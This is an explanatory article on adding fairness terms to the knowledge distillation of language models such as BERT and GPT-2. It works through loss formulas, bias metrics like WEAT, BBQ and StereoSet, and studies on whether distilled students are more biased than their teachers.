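# Fairness terms in the distillation of language models, and whether they beat plain distillation

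## What is distillation, and where could a fairness term enter it?

Knowledge distillation is a way of training a small machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a large, already trained model, the teacher. Engineers do it mostly to save time and computing power. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) shrank the language model BERT from 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 66 million. Their student ran 60% faster and kept 97% of BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tests.

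Language models pick up associations between social groups and jobs or traits from their training text, and a student may inherit them from its teacher. Some researchers have changed the distillation loss, the quantity that training minimizes, to make the student less biased. Here, "fairness term" means any such change, whether to the formula, the teacher's predictions or the training examples, and "plain distillation" means distillation without one.

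The best-documented experiments date from 2022 and use BERT or GPT-2, which are tiny by 2026 standards, but the basic method has lasted. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) still defines distillation as training a student to match the teacher's output probabilities. It mentions two extensions for models that write text: sequence-level distillation, where the student trains on whole passages written by the teacher, and on-policy distillation, where the student trains on its own passages, using the teacher's predictions as corrections.

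### Predicting a word

According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word from all the previous ones. Given "She works as a", the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. To write text, a program draws one entry, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

BERT learns to fill in blanks instead. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random and trained the model to recover them from the context on both sides. They replaced only 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker, because the marker never appears when people later adapt the model to a task. They replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the remaining 10% unchanged.

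In ordinary training, each position has one correct answer, the word that appears in the text. A trained model's prediction contains more information. For a blank after "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gives high probability to "day" and "life", and Sanh and colleagues note a long tail of less likely words, including "future", "story" and "world". All of these words fit, and a student trained on the full prediction learns this from a single sentence.

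Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced training on such "soft targets" at a raised temperature in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. In one experiment, they distilled a classifier of handwritten digits but left every 3 out of the student's training set. After they raised the constant added to the student's score for "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. A student could presumably learn a stereotype the same way, even if its own training text does not contain it.

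### The two parts of the loss

Plain distillation usually adds up two quantities, each with a weight:

loss = a × data term + b × imitation term

The data term rewards the student for predicting the word that actually appears in the text. It is the cross-entropy, −Σ yᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the student's probability for word i and yᵢ is the target. Only one word is correct, so y is 1 for that word and 0 for the rest, and the sum reduces to −log s(correct word). This is zero when the student gives the correct word a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

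The imitation term compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, tᵢ. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ tᵢ log(tᵢ/sᵢ), which is zero when the two lists agree. Sanh and colleagues also use cross-entropy for this term, with t in place of y. This differs from the KL divergence by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so both train the student identically. Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, print the divergence with the student's probabilities first, which generally gives a different number.

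Before the comparison, both models' predictions pass through a temperature, T. A model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each word and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the normal prediction, and a higher T flattens it. Hinton and colleagues flatten it because a confident teacher may give one wrong answer a probability of a millionth and another a billionth. The ratio between them is informative, but probabilities that small barely affect the loss. Raising T also shrinks the training signal from the imitation term by a factor of roughly T², so they multiply that term by T² to keep it in balance with the data term. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

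Suppose both models must predict the last word of "She works as a doctor", and only three words are possible.

| | nurse | doctor | pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's raw scores | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student's raw scores | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 1 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
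| Student's probabilities, T = 2 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |

The data term is −log 0.468, or 0.76 (with natural logarithms). The KL divergence at T = 2 is 0.12, and multiplying it by T² = 4 gives 0.48. Weighting each term by one half gives a loss of 0.62.

The two terms move the student in opposite directions here. The data term raises the score of "doctor" and lowers that of "nurse", because the text has "doctor". The imitation term does the reverse, because the teacher gives "nurse" the higher probability. For "nurse" the two pushes are almost equal, 0.47 down and 0.49 up. This student began with equal scores for the two jobs, and the imitation term pulls it towards the stereotype. If the sentence read "She works as a nurse", both terms would pull it towards the stereotype.

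DistilBERT has a third term. Inside the network, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers that the model computes on the way to its prediction. The cosine term penalises the angle between the student's vectors and the teacher's, so that they come to point in the same direction:

loss = a × data term + b × imitation term + c × cosine term

Sanh and colleagues removed each term in turn to measure its contribution. The average GLUE score fell by 2.96 points without the imitation term, 1.46 without the cosine term, and 0.31 without the data term. This is a problem for anyone who wants a fair student, because the imitation term, which contributes the most to performance, also copies the teacher's biases. Gupta and colleagues dropped the cosine term, arguing that biased internal vectors are hard to correct. They kept the other two, each with a weight of 0.5, and used a temperature of 2.

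### What "bias" means here

"Fairness" can refer to several different concerns. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that their motivations were often vague and inconsistent. They sorted these motivations using an older distinction between two kinds of harm. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a social group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Stereotyping is one form. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, for example when a hiring tool passes over qualified women for engineering jobs.

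A model that continues "She works as a" with "nurse" and "He works as a" with "doctor" does representational harm even if no one uses it for hiring. Researchers often assume that this leads to allocational harm, such as unfair hiring decisions. Of the 146 papers, 30 gave allocational harms as a motive, and four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing them.

Work on distillation also mostly concerns stereotyped associations between gender and occupations or fields of study. It treats gender as binary, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to how little non-binary context language models encode. Their working definition of fairness is counterfactual, meaning that a model is fair if its predictions stay similar when someone swaps the gendered words in the input. Studies measure fairness in several ways, and the results do not always agree.

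### Two opposite expectations

Plain distillation could plausibly reduce bias or increase it. Xu and Hu (2022), in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, set out a hypothesis for each outcome. Under "Memorization", a large model has room to store the undesirable contents of its training text in detail, and a smaller one retains less of them. Under "Winner Takes it All", a smaller model has to simplify, so it captures fewer of the rarer patterns and relies more on crude shortcuts such as "nurses are women". Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Amplifies Gender Bias and How to Mitigate*, take the second view and cite earlier work in which models of limited capacity relied on biases in their data.

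Both mechanisms could operate at once, on different associations, and published results are mixed. If plain distillation already makes students less biased than their teachers, a fairness term has to reduce bias further, and comparing its student only with the teacher would credit the term with what plain distillation does anyway. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* notes that compression can change social bias in ways that standard performance metrics do not reflect, so the usual quality checks will not settle the question.

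### Where a fairness term can enter

The most direct place to add a fairness term is the teacher's output. Gupta and colleagues run the teacher on a sentence and on its gender-swapped copy, then combine the two predictions into one target. In the invented case above, the teacher's scores for "He works as a" might be 2 for "nurse", 4 for "doctor" and 0 for "pilot". Averaging them with the scores for "She works as a" gives 3, 3 and 0, so the imitation term no longer favours "nurse" over "doctor". Delobelle and Berendt (2022), in *Fair Distillation*, use a simpler rule for BERT-style models. Wherever the teacher predicts "he" and "she" with different probabilities, they replace both with the mean.

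These changes affect only the imitation term. The data term still rewards the student for predicting whatever the text contains, including stereotypes. Delobelle and Berendt knew this but didn't correct it, because they thought the text's own probabilities were a useful signal. They did, however, start their student from random values, because DistilBERT starts from a copy of every second layer of its teacher, which could carry over associations before training begins.

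A researcher can also change the training text, most simply by adding counterfactual copies with the gendered words swapped. This affects both terms of the loss, because the student is trained to predict the words of the swapped sentences and to match the teacher's predictions on them. But it does not correct the teacher's predictions, so a teacher that tends to predict "nurse" after "she" will still do so in the new sentences.

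Ahn and colleagues change both the student's inputs and the teacher's output. When a word such as "he" or "she" comes up, they feed the student a blend of the two words' input vectors, λ × male + (1 − λ) × female, with λ drawn at random. They blend the teacher's raw scores for the pair in the same proportion.

Temperature is a fourth possibility. BAT-KD, a method for hate speech classifiers in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), detects the type of bias in each training example and adjusts the temperature accordingly. This remedy is limited because a higher temperature narrows the gaps between probabilities but never changes their order. In the invented example, "nurse" leads "doctor" by 0.87 to 0.12 at T = 1 and still leads by 0.40 to 0.33 at T = 10.

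Last, one can leave everything else alone and add a separate penalty:

loss = plain loss + λ × penalty

Here λ is a fixed weight that the researcher chooses. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) gives an example from the tuning of diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in many positions over several rounds. Its penalty pushes the likelihoods of words for contrasting groups, such as "man" and "woman", towards the same value. One version uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is zero when they are equal.

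Most of the best-known work on distilled language models, including the methods of Gupta, of Delobelle and Berendt, and of Ahn, alters the targets, the text or the inputs and then minimises the ordinary distillation loss. Readers will probably take "fairness-increasing loss" to mean the last design described above, but these methods have no λ to adjust. The strength of their correction therefore depends on the weights that the data and imitation terms already carry.

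### What to compare it with

A claim that a fairness term "works" means little without the model on the other side of the comparison. Gupta and colleagues report four baselines, and they are a good checklist for any paper in this area:

- The teacher. This comparison shows whether bias rose or fell overall, but it mixes the effect of the fairness term with the effect of distillation.
- A public distilled model, such as the DistilGPT-2 that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, offers for download with a warning about "persistent bias issues". Its training data and settings usually differ from the researchers' own.
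- A plain student that the same researchers trained on the same data with the same settings. Only this one isolates the fairness term.
- A plain student debiased afterwards, for example by further training on gender-swapped text. If this does as well, there is little reason to build fairness into distillation itself.

The second and third are different models. Gupta's own plain student was trained on a tenth of the text used to train the public one, and it was slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with a perplexity of 40.88 against 39.25 (lower is better). The student that was debiased afterwards started from the public model, so it began with slightly better language quality than the students with fairness terms.

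Two other baselines are occasionally used. Ahn and colleagues distil a student from a teacher that has already been debiased. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) adds a model of the student's size trained without a teacher, which helps to distinguish the effects of small size from those of imitation.

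## How do these studies measure bias?

Researchers measure bias in the text a model writes, in its internal vectors, in the probabilities it gives to a missing word, and in its answers after further training on a task. They often call the vector and probability measures "intrinsic" and the task measures "extrinsic". The scales differ, and a higher score is better on two of them.

| Measure | Computed from | Score of an unbiased model |
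|---|---|---|
| Equitability ratio | Gendered words in generated text | 1 (the maximum) |
| Association tests (WEAT, SEAT, CEAT) | Internal vectors | 0 |
| Log probability bias score | Probabilities of "he" and "she" in a blank | 0 |
| DisCo | Words predicted after "he" and after "she" | 0 |
| True-positive-rate gap | Occupations guessed from biographies | 0 |
| Fraction neutral | Inferences about a person's gender | 1 (the maximum) |
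| StereoSet | Choices between a stereotype and its opposite | 50% |
| WinoBias | Accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0 (no gap) |
| BBQ | Answers to questions about two people | 0 |

### Generated text

*BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021) provides sentence openings from English Wikipedia for language models to continue. It has about 20,000 of these prompts, on topics including professions, race, religion and politics. Gupta and colleagues use the 10,195 prompts about professions, which fall into 18 groups such as healthcare and engineering. Two examples are "A flight nurse is a registered" and "An animator is an artist who".

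A program then labels each continuation as male, female or neutral. It looks up a vector for every word w and computes how closely that vector points in the direction d = she − he:

g(w) = (w · d) / (|w| |d|)

The result lies between −1 and 1 and is positive for words on the "she" side. A text counts as female if its most strongly gendered word scores above 0.25, and as male if that word scores below −0.25. In ordinary word vectors, "nurse" falls on the "she" side, so a text could count as female just for mentioning nurses. Gupta and colleagues therefore use vectors that other researchers had edited to remove gender from neutral words. They concede that some remains.

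For each profession group, with m male and f female texts, the score is

equitability ratio = min(m/f, f/m)

Thirty male and 60 female texts score 0.5, the same score as 60 male and 30 female texts. Gupta and colleagues report the average score across all groups and the score of the worst group.

The ratio excludes neutral texts, so a model that writes 3 male texts, 6 female texts and a thousand neutral ones also scores 0.5. Chance alone also tends to lower the ratio below 1. If a model is equally likely to write male and female texts, 100 gendered texts will typically split about 54 to 46, which gives 0.85. The effect is larger in smaller samples, so groups with few gendered texts will look less fair than they are.

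*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that BOLD's creators hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to validate the labels. This gives some support to the labelling of single texts. Using the ratio to measure bias also assumes that every profession should come out half male and half female, which is a separate choice.

### Internal vectors

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) began as a way to show that word vectors reproduce the associations that psychologists find in people with the Implicit Association Test. It needs two lists of group words, A (woman, girl) and B (man, boy), and two lists of attribute words, X (art, poetry) and Y (science, maths). Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, define the association of a group word t as

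s(t) = mean cosine between t and the X words − mean cosine between t and the Y words

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The final score is an effect size:

effect size = (mean of s over A − mean of s over B) / (standard deviation of s over A and B together)

Suppose s is 0.10 for "woman", 0.06 for "girl", −0.04 for "man" and −0.08 for "boy". The means are 0.08 for the female words and −0.06 for the male words, and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.073. The effect size is therefore 1.92, close to the maximum of 2 for lists of equal length. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a high effect size doesn't mean that the associations are large. If a fairness term shrank all four associations to a tenth of their size, the effect size would still be 1.92.

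WEAT was designed for systems that give each word one fixed vector, but BERT and GPT-2 compute a new vector for a word in every context. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) therefore places the words in bland sentences such as "This is [word]." and compares the sentence vectors. The contextual version, CEAT, takes vectors from many natural sentences and pools the effect sizes.

### Missing words

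With a BERT-style model, one can compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" directly. Suppose that for the blank in "___ is a doctor" the model gives "he" 0.6 and "she" 0.2. Part of this difference may have nothing to do with doctors, because "he" may simply be more common in the training text. To correct for that, the log probability bias score uses a second prediction with the profession blanked out too, which supplies a prior probability for each pronoun:

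score = log(p(he) / prior(he)) − log(p(she) / prior(she))

If the priors are 0.4 and 0.2, the score is log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.2/0.2), or 0.41. Without the correction it would be 1.10. A positive score means that the word "doctor" raises the probability of "he" relative to "she". However, the correction hides any bias that is the same for every job. A model that gives "he" three times the probability of "she" in every sentence scores 0, which is the score for no bias.

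Delobelle and Berendt apply the score to job titles from the 1,000 best-paid entries in a salary dataset, as a stand-in for prestigious jobs, so their test does not cover stereotypes about low-paid work. Their fairness term also makes the teacher's probabilities for "he" and "she" equal, which is very close to what the score measures. A good score therefore shows that the student learned to equalize these probabilities, but it is weaker evidence that the student stereotypes less in other ways.

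DisCo, short for "discovery of correlations", instead keeps the gendered word in the sentence and has the model fill in the blank, as in "He is a ___" and "She is a ___". The original version counts the predicted words that differ significantly between the two, so it cannot fall below 0. Delobelle and Berendt found no significant words that way and switched to the difference in probabilities, which can be negative. If "doctor" has a probability of 0.03 after "he" and 0.05 after "she", the male-minus-female difference is −0.02, which is a small bias in the unexpected direction and not a better score than 0.

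### Tasks

Bias in Bios is a collection of short online biographies. A researcher trains the model to guess each person's occupation and then compares its true positive rates, meaning the share of actual surgeons, say, whom it recognises as surgeons:

gap = true positive rate for women − true positive rate for men

If the model recognises 80% of the female surgeons and 90% of the male ones, the gap is −0.10. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) describe the general principle of equal rates for every group, usually called Equality of Opportunity. Of the measures here, this gap is the closest to allocational harms such as unfair hiring. A summary over many occupations should use the gaps' absolute values, because otherwise a shortfall for female surgeons could cancel one for male nurses.

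Bias-NLI uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Its nearly two million sentence pairs come from templates. One pair is "The physician bought a car" and "The woman bought a car". The first sentence doesn't state the physician's gender, so the right answer is "neutral", as it is for every pair in the set.

fraction neutral = pairs the model calls neutral / all pairs

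A model that answers "neutral" for 700 pairs out of 1,000 scores 0.7, and a higher score is better. Hessenthaler and colleagues also use Bias-STS, in which the model rates how similar two sentences are. For example, it compares "A nurse is walking" with "A man is walking", and then with "A woman is walking". The score is the average absolute difference between the two ratings, so lower is better.

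### Stereotype benchmarks

StereoSet pairs stereotyped sentences with opposite ones. Its stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotyped sentence as more likely. A third, unrelated option tests whether the model rates meaningful sentences above meaningless ones. CrowS-Pairs works similarly, but its paired sentences differ in the group they mention ("black people" or "white people") rather than the attribute. WinoBias sentences contain two occupations and a pronoun, and the model must match the pronoun to the right occupation. The score is the difference in accuracy between pronouns that fit the occupational stereotype and those that go against it.

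BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was. The options are the man, the woman and "unknown", and with so little information "unknown" is correct. A second version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes, so that there is a definite answer. The bias score for the clear version is

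s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

The score for the ambiguous version is the same quantity multiplied by the share of wrong answers. Studies usually report both scores as percentages, from −100 to 100.

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, checked samples from four of these benchmarks for tests that do not measure what they are meant to. The title comes from a StereoSet item labelled as a test of racial stereotypes. The item opens with "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon" and then offers two sentences about an exchange student, one describing the student as a star of art shows and plays and the other as a star of the football team. A CrowS-Pairs item compares a bet on a Scottish horse with one on an American horse. The share of tests without any flaw was 0% to 6% for the two parts of StereoSet, 3% for CrowS-Pairs,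 22% to 38% for the two parts of WinoBias, and 58% for Winogender, a smaller pronoun test.

When a study compares a student and its teacher on the same items, typos in those items merely add noise. But if an item contains no stereotype, as with the salmon question, a difference between the two models on it doesn't show which is fairer.

### Why the measures disagree

Gupta and colleagues found that the students that wrote more balanced text did not do better on CEAT or Bias in Bios. These results can differ because the equitability ratio depends on which words a model writes after a prompt, while Bias in Bios involves further training, which can introduce its own biases.

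Two students trained on the same data can also get different scores if they start from different random values. Hessenthaler and colleagues therefore trained three teachers for each task, and they criticise Xu and Hu for not accounting for this randomness. They also consider some of the measures brittle, so they combine intrinsic and extrinsic ones.

The larger dispute is over whether intrinsic scores predict anything about how systems perform on tasks. To test this, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made word vectors more or less biased, either by removing some stereotyped (or counter-stereotyped) sentences from the training text or by pushing the vectors of pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or together. After each change, they remeasured WEAT and the performance gap of a system built on the vectors. They tested hundreds of models, covering pronoun resolution in English and hate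 speech detection in English and Spanish.

No positive correlation held across the settings. The clearest one was on WinoBias, which uses career words much as WEAT does, but it appeared only with vectors from word2vec and disappeared with those from fastText. In some of the hate speech experiments, the correlation was negative. Even before any tampering, the choice between word2vec and fastText could reverse the direction of the bias. Precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

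Both systems give each word a single fixed vector, so the experiment did not cover models like BERT, though Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought more complicated models were unlikely to restore the link. The experiment also tested only classifiers, not generated text.

Later work found the link under narrower conditions. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the experiment with WEAT word lists taken from the task data. The correlation with WinoBias was now moderate to high, but there was still little or none with hate speech detection. Even at a WEAT score of 0, an F1 gap of about 0.1 remained on WinoBias (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1), and the paper warns against using one test in place of the other. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) used modern language models and found that one variant of WEAT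 correlated strongly with bias on Bias in Bios, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less. That result comes from five models, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

The choice of text also affects how well an intrinsic measure predicts task bias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure that had correlated strongly with task bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. The measure explained 2.5% of the variation in task bias when computed on WinoBias sentences instead.

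A second argument for intrinsic measures doesn't depend on whether they predict a model's behaviour. Delobelle and Berendt point out that people also use a model's internal vectors directly, so bias there is worth reducing for its own sake. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues accept that WEAT is a good tool for describing bias in human texts. Both points are reasonable, but neither is evidence that a student with a better WEAT score will treat job applicants more fairly. The more recent *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that intrinsic measures can disagree with each other, and that a model's score on one can change while its behaviour in use stays the same.

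### When weak or evasive answers look fair

A student is usually less capable than its teacher, and on many of these measures a model can score as fair because it performs badly. A model that answers "neutral" to everything gets a perfect fraction-neutral score. A classifier that never predicts "surgeon" has no accuracy gap between male and female surgeons because it misclassifies all of them.

*Beyond Bias Scores* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2025) found that a model can give lopsided answers and still have a low bias score. It tested nine small models of 0.5 to 5 billion parameters on BBQ, and all nine had bias scores within about 15 points of zero. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, picked option A for 5,186 of about 5,263 gender questions. Because the order of the options was random, its answers split almost evenly into 1,693 stereotyped, 1,788 counter-stereotyped and 1,781 "unknown". On disability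 questions, the same model chose the stereotyped group 1,077 times and the other group 7 times. Its score was still low because BBQ pairs each unflattering question with a flattering one, so always naming the same person cancels out.

StereoSet can fail in the same way. In its fill-in-the-blank part, Gemma3-4B chose the stereotype 710 times, the opposite 711 times and the unrelated word 685 times. Its stereotype score is 49.96%, almost the ideal 50%, but random guessing would produce about the same score. Manduru and Domeniconi call this "vacuous neutrality". Phi-4-Mini, a model of similar size, avoided it by combining low bias scores with more than 95% on their accuracy measure for BBQ questions with a definite answer.

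Abstaining is harder to judge because "unknown" is the right answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 such questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 15 and the opposite answer to 5. Its bias score is 10. If it never abstained but kept the same three-to-one preference, it would score 50. The lower score is appropriate because abstaining is correct here, but the model still prefers the stereotyped answer when it doesn't abstain.

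*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) tested 30 models for such hidden preferences. It compared BBQ with UnQover, a benchmark of similarly underspecified questions that has no "unknown" option. Instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests) often abstained on BBQ but showed stereotyped preferences again on UnQover, especially the smaller models. Tuning had barely changed the models' internal vectors, which suggests that it had mostly taught the models when not to answer.

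Abstaining worsened the bias score of one small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B. Tuning raised its average score from 12 to 16 on ambiguous questions and from 18 to 31 on clear ones. The tuned model abstained often, but disproportionately on questions it had previously answered against the stereotype, so its remaining answers leaned further towards the stereotype.

A distilled student's bias score is safer to interpret alongside a measure of its competence on the same kind of material. Gupta and colleagues do this for generated text by reporting perplexity. But weak models don't always score as neutral. GPT-2, used in many of the distillation experiments, scored 72 on BBQ's ambiguous questions and 96 on the clear ones, by far the most stereotyped result in the study by Jeong and colleagues.

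## Is a plainly distilled model more biased than its teacher?

A plainly distilled model is sometimes more biased than its teacher, but published results conflict. In the most thorough experiment, distilled BERT students were often more biased than their teachers. In another, smaller GPT-2 students were less toxic than larger ones, and less biased on one of two tests. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how tests score a model that has become worse at language.

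### BERT students of many sizes

Hessenthaler and colleagues used two tasks, natural language inference and rating the similarity of two sentences. The three teachers for each task were 12-layer BERT models, each trained from a different random start. They varied the students' depth from 12 layers to 1 for inference and from 10 to 1 for similarity. In a second set of students, they kept four layers and reduced the width from 768 numbers per internal vector (BERT's own width) to 96. They also compared students that started from random values with those that started from copies of the teacher's layers.

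The students learned from the teacher's predictions at a temperature of 4 or 8. Students that started with random weights had an extra loss term that pulled their internal vectors towards the teacher's.

Students with 12 to 6 layers were often more biased than their teachers, even though the 12-layer students were no smaller than their teachers and about as accurate on natural language inference. This held for most of the tests, which covered gender, race, age and illness. On Bias-NLI, for example, the students gave the correct answer, "neutral", less often. Bias usually peaked at 4 layers. Students with fewer layers were mostly less biased, but their accuracy on inference also dropped more sharply. Hessenthaler and colleagues single out one exception, a WEAT test about illness. Making the students narrower had broadly the same effect as removing layers.

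These tendencies come from noisy data, in which bias scores varied more from run to run than accuracy did, especially among the teachers. On Bias-NLI, a shortage of test items can't explain this variation, because the dataset has nearly two million. Hessenthaler and colleagues plot averages over the three teachers with 90% confidence intervals. With only three runs, such an interval normally extends about 1.7 standard deviations either side of the average, so chance could easily produce a modest gap between student and teacher. Most students scored in roughly the same range as their teachers, which suggests that the students inherited most of their bias.

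Bias-NLI also penalises some errors that are unrelated to gender. If a student labels "The physician bought a car" as contradicting both "The woman bought a car" and "The man bought a car", both answers lower its score even though it treated men and women alike. WEAT and SEAT do not have this problem, and they showed roughly the same pattern.

### Can limited capacity explain it?

Hessenthaler and colleagues suggest that models of limited capacity rely more on biases in their training data. This "Winner Takes it All" hypothesis fits the peak at four layers but not the results for the 12-layer students. Those students had the same number of layers and the same width as their teachers, and so the same capacity, but were still often more biased. Unless the difference was noise, something else about the training must have contributed.

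One possible explanation is the students' training data. BERT was trained on a large amount of general text before it learned either task. In the main experiment on depth, the students started from random weights, so they had to learn English from the inference examples and the teacher's outputs on them. A student can match its teacher on sentences like these and still differ from it on others. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* similarly argues that the text used for distillation shows only part of the teacher's behaviour, so the student gets little guidance on rarer cases. However, that paper measures truthfulness and moral judgement in distilled GPT-2 and Qwen models, not social bias.

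The student's starting values may also affect its bias. In a separate test with four-layer students, Hessenthaler and colleagues copied either a single layer from the teacher or all the corresponding layers. The choice had a large effect on both accuracy and bias. They did not identify a starting point that was reliably fairer, and concluded that developers need to measure bias after every distillation.

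It would also help to compare a 12-layer network that starts from random values and learns the same task from ordinary labels, without a teacher. If it were as biased as the distilled network, the missing general training would be the likelier cause of the bias. If it were less biased, the likelier cause would be imitation of the teacher.

### GPT-2 students that wrote less toxic text

Xu and Hu reached a more favourable conclusion about distillation. They distilled the 12-layer GPT-2 into students with 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, each starting from GPT-2's own layers. Two more students started from random values and performed much worse. All the students trained on about a hundredth of OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

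The main experiment measured toxicity, or rude and abusive text, which is related to social bias but distinct from it. Each model continued four sets of prompts. One set had 1,200 harmless openings from web passages that later turned toxic. The other three had 4,000 openings each, taken from toxic, harmless and randomly chosen Wikipedia comments. A classifier scored the continuations. Toxicity fell steadily with model size on all four sets.

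Memorisation of abusive text might explain the first result, because those prompts came from the kind of text GPT-2 had trained on. Xu and Hu therefore added the Wikipedia comments, which they say GPT-2 had never trained on. Toxicity fell there too, and they don't explain why.

To test gender bias, Xu and Hu used 1,584 WinoBias sentences in pairs that differ only in the pronoun. They counted how often each model preferred the sentence that went against the stereotype, such as one that calls a farmer "she". Smaller students preferred it more often. On StereoSet, which covers race, nationality, gender and profession, the results stayed roughly flat. Xu and Hu trust WinoBias more because a model may choose between StereoSet's sentences based on their coherence. They also say that either pattern could be due to chance. Blodgett and colleagues found flaws in most of the items they checked from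 both benchmarks, so neither result is strong evidence.

Two differences between the students and GPT-2 could have produced these results without any change in attitude towards social groups. One is the length of the texts. Xu and Hu report these averages for the Wikipedia prompts:

| Model | Toxic prompts | Random prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 4 layers | 93.7 | 110.7 | 113.3 |
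| Student, 6 layers | 91.8 | 108.4 | 110.9 |
| Student, 8 layers | 90.4 | 107.8 | 109.6 |
| Student, 10 layers | 89.4 | 107.6 | 110.1 |
| Public DistilGPT-2 | 165.3 | 174.9 | 175.6 |
| GPT-2 | 185.2 | 197.5 | 199.0 |

The students' texts are about half as long as GPT-2's, and a longer text has more chances to contain something toxic. If each stretch of 100 words had a 10% chance of being toxic, a text of 200 words would have a 19% chance. Length could therefore explain much of the gap between GPT-2 and its students. It can't explain the trend among the students, because their texts are almost equally long and the smallest student's are slightly longer than the others'.

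The other difference is perplexity, which does change with student size. The smaller students were worse at predicting text, and the models with the worst perplexity also looked the least toxic and biased. Xu and Hu acknowledge this weakness, but say it is hard to give a heavily compressed model the same perplexity as the original. They plan to narrow the gap in later experiments. Poor language skills could also explain the WinoBias result, because a model that chose the pronoun at random would look unbiased.

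Xu and Hu address the objection that any small model would look less toxic. They tested the small, medium and large versions of DialoGPT, a conversational model, none of which are distilled, and found that toxicity and bias did not fall as the model got smaller. Toxicity did fall between the 3-billion-parameter version of Blenderbot, another conversational model, and its distilled 400-million-parameter version. They conclude that distillation, rather than size, reduced the toxicity.

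This weakens the objection about size but not the one about quality. The DialoGPT models were trained normally, whereas the GPT-2 students had several layers removed and were then trained on a small sample. Removing the same layers from GPT-2 and training it on the same sample without a teacher would show whether imitating the teacher affects bias.

### Lower bias as lost knowledge

*DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) tests more directly whether a model is fair or just weak. The benchmark has 2,506 sentences with a gendered word blanked out. In 1,522 of them, nothing indicates the person's gender, so a fair model should give male and female words similar probabilities. In the other 984, the context shows the gender, as it would in "My sister said that ___ was tired", and a good model should strongly prefer words of that gender.

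For each sentence, they take the highest probability of any male word and the highest of any female word, and compute the difference. The two scores are

gender-specific score = average difference on the sentences with a clue

gender-neutral score = 1 − average difference on the sentences without one

Their overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. A person who did the same task scored 93.85 out of 100. The table also gives the share of gender-specific sentences in which the model's first choice was a gendered word, whether or not the gender was right.

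| Model | Gender-specific score | Gender-neutral score | Overall score | First choice is a gendered word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.02 | 63.91 | 60.82 | 79.98% |
| BERT with counterfactual augmentation | 34.05 | 86.44 | 48.85 | 71.14% |
| DistilBERT | 30.05 | 93.55 | 45.49 | 58.33% |

DistilBERT looks far more neutral than BERT in sentences that call for neutrality, but it also shows a much weaker gender preference in sentences that make the gender clear. It often doesn't predict a gendered word at all. Zakizadeh and colleagues think this explains its apparent fairness, because when all gendered words have low probabilities, the differences between them are also small.

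Suppose a teacher gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2, and its student gives them 0.15 and 0.05. The difference shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, so the neutral score rises from 0.6 to 0.9. But both models give "he" three times the probability of "she", so a measure based on the ratio would not change.

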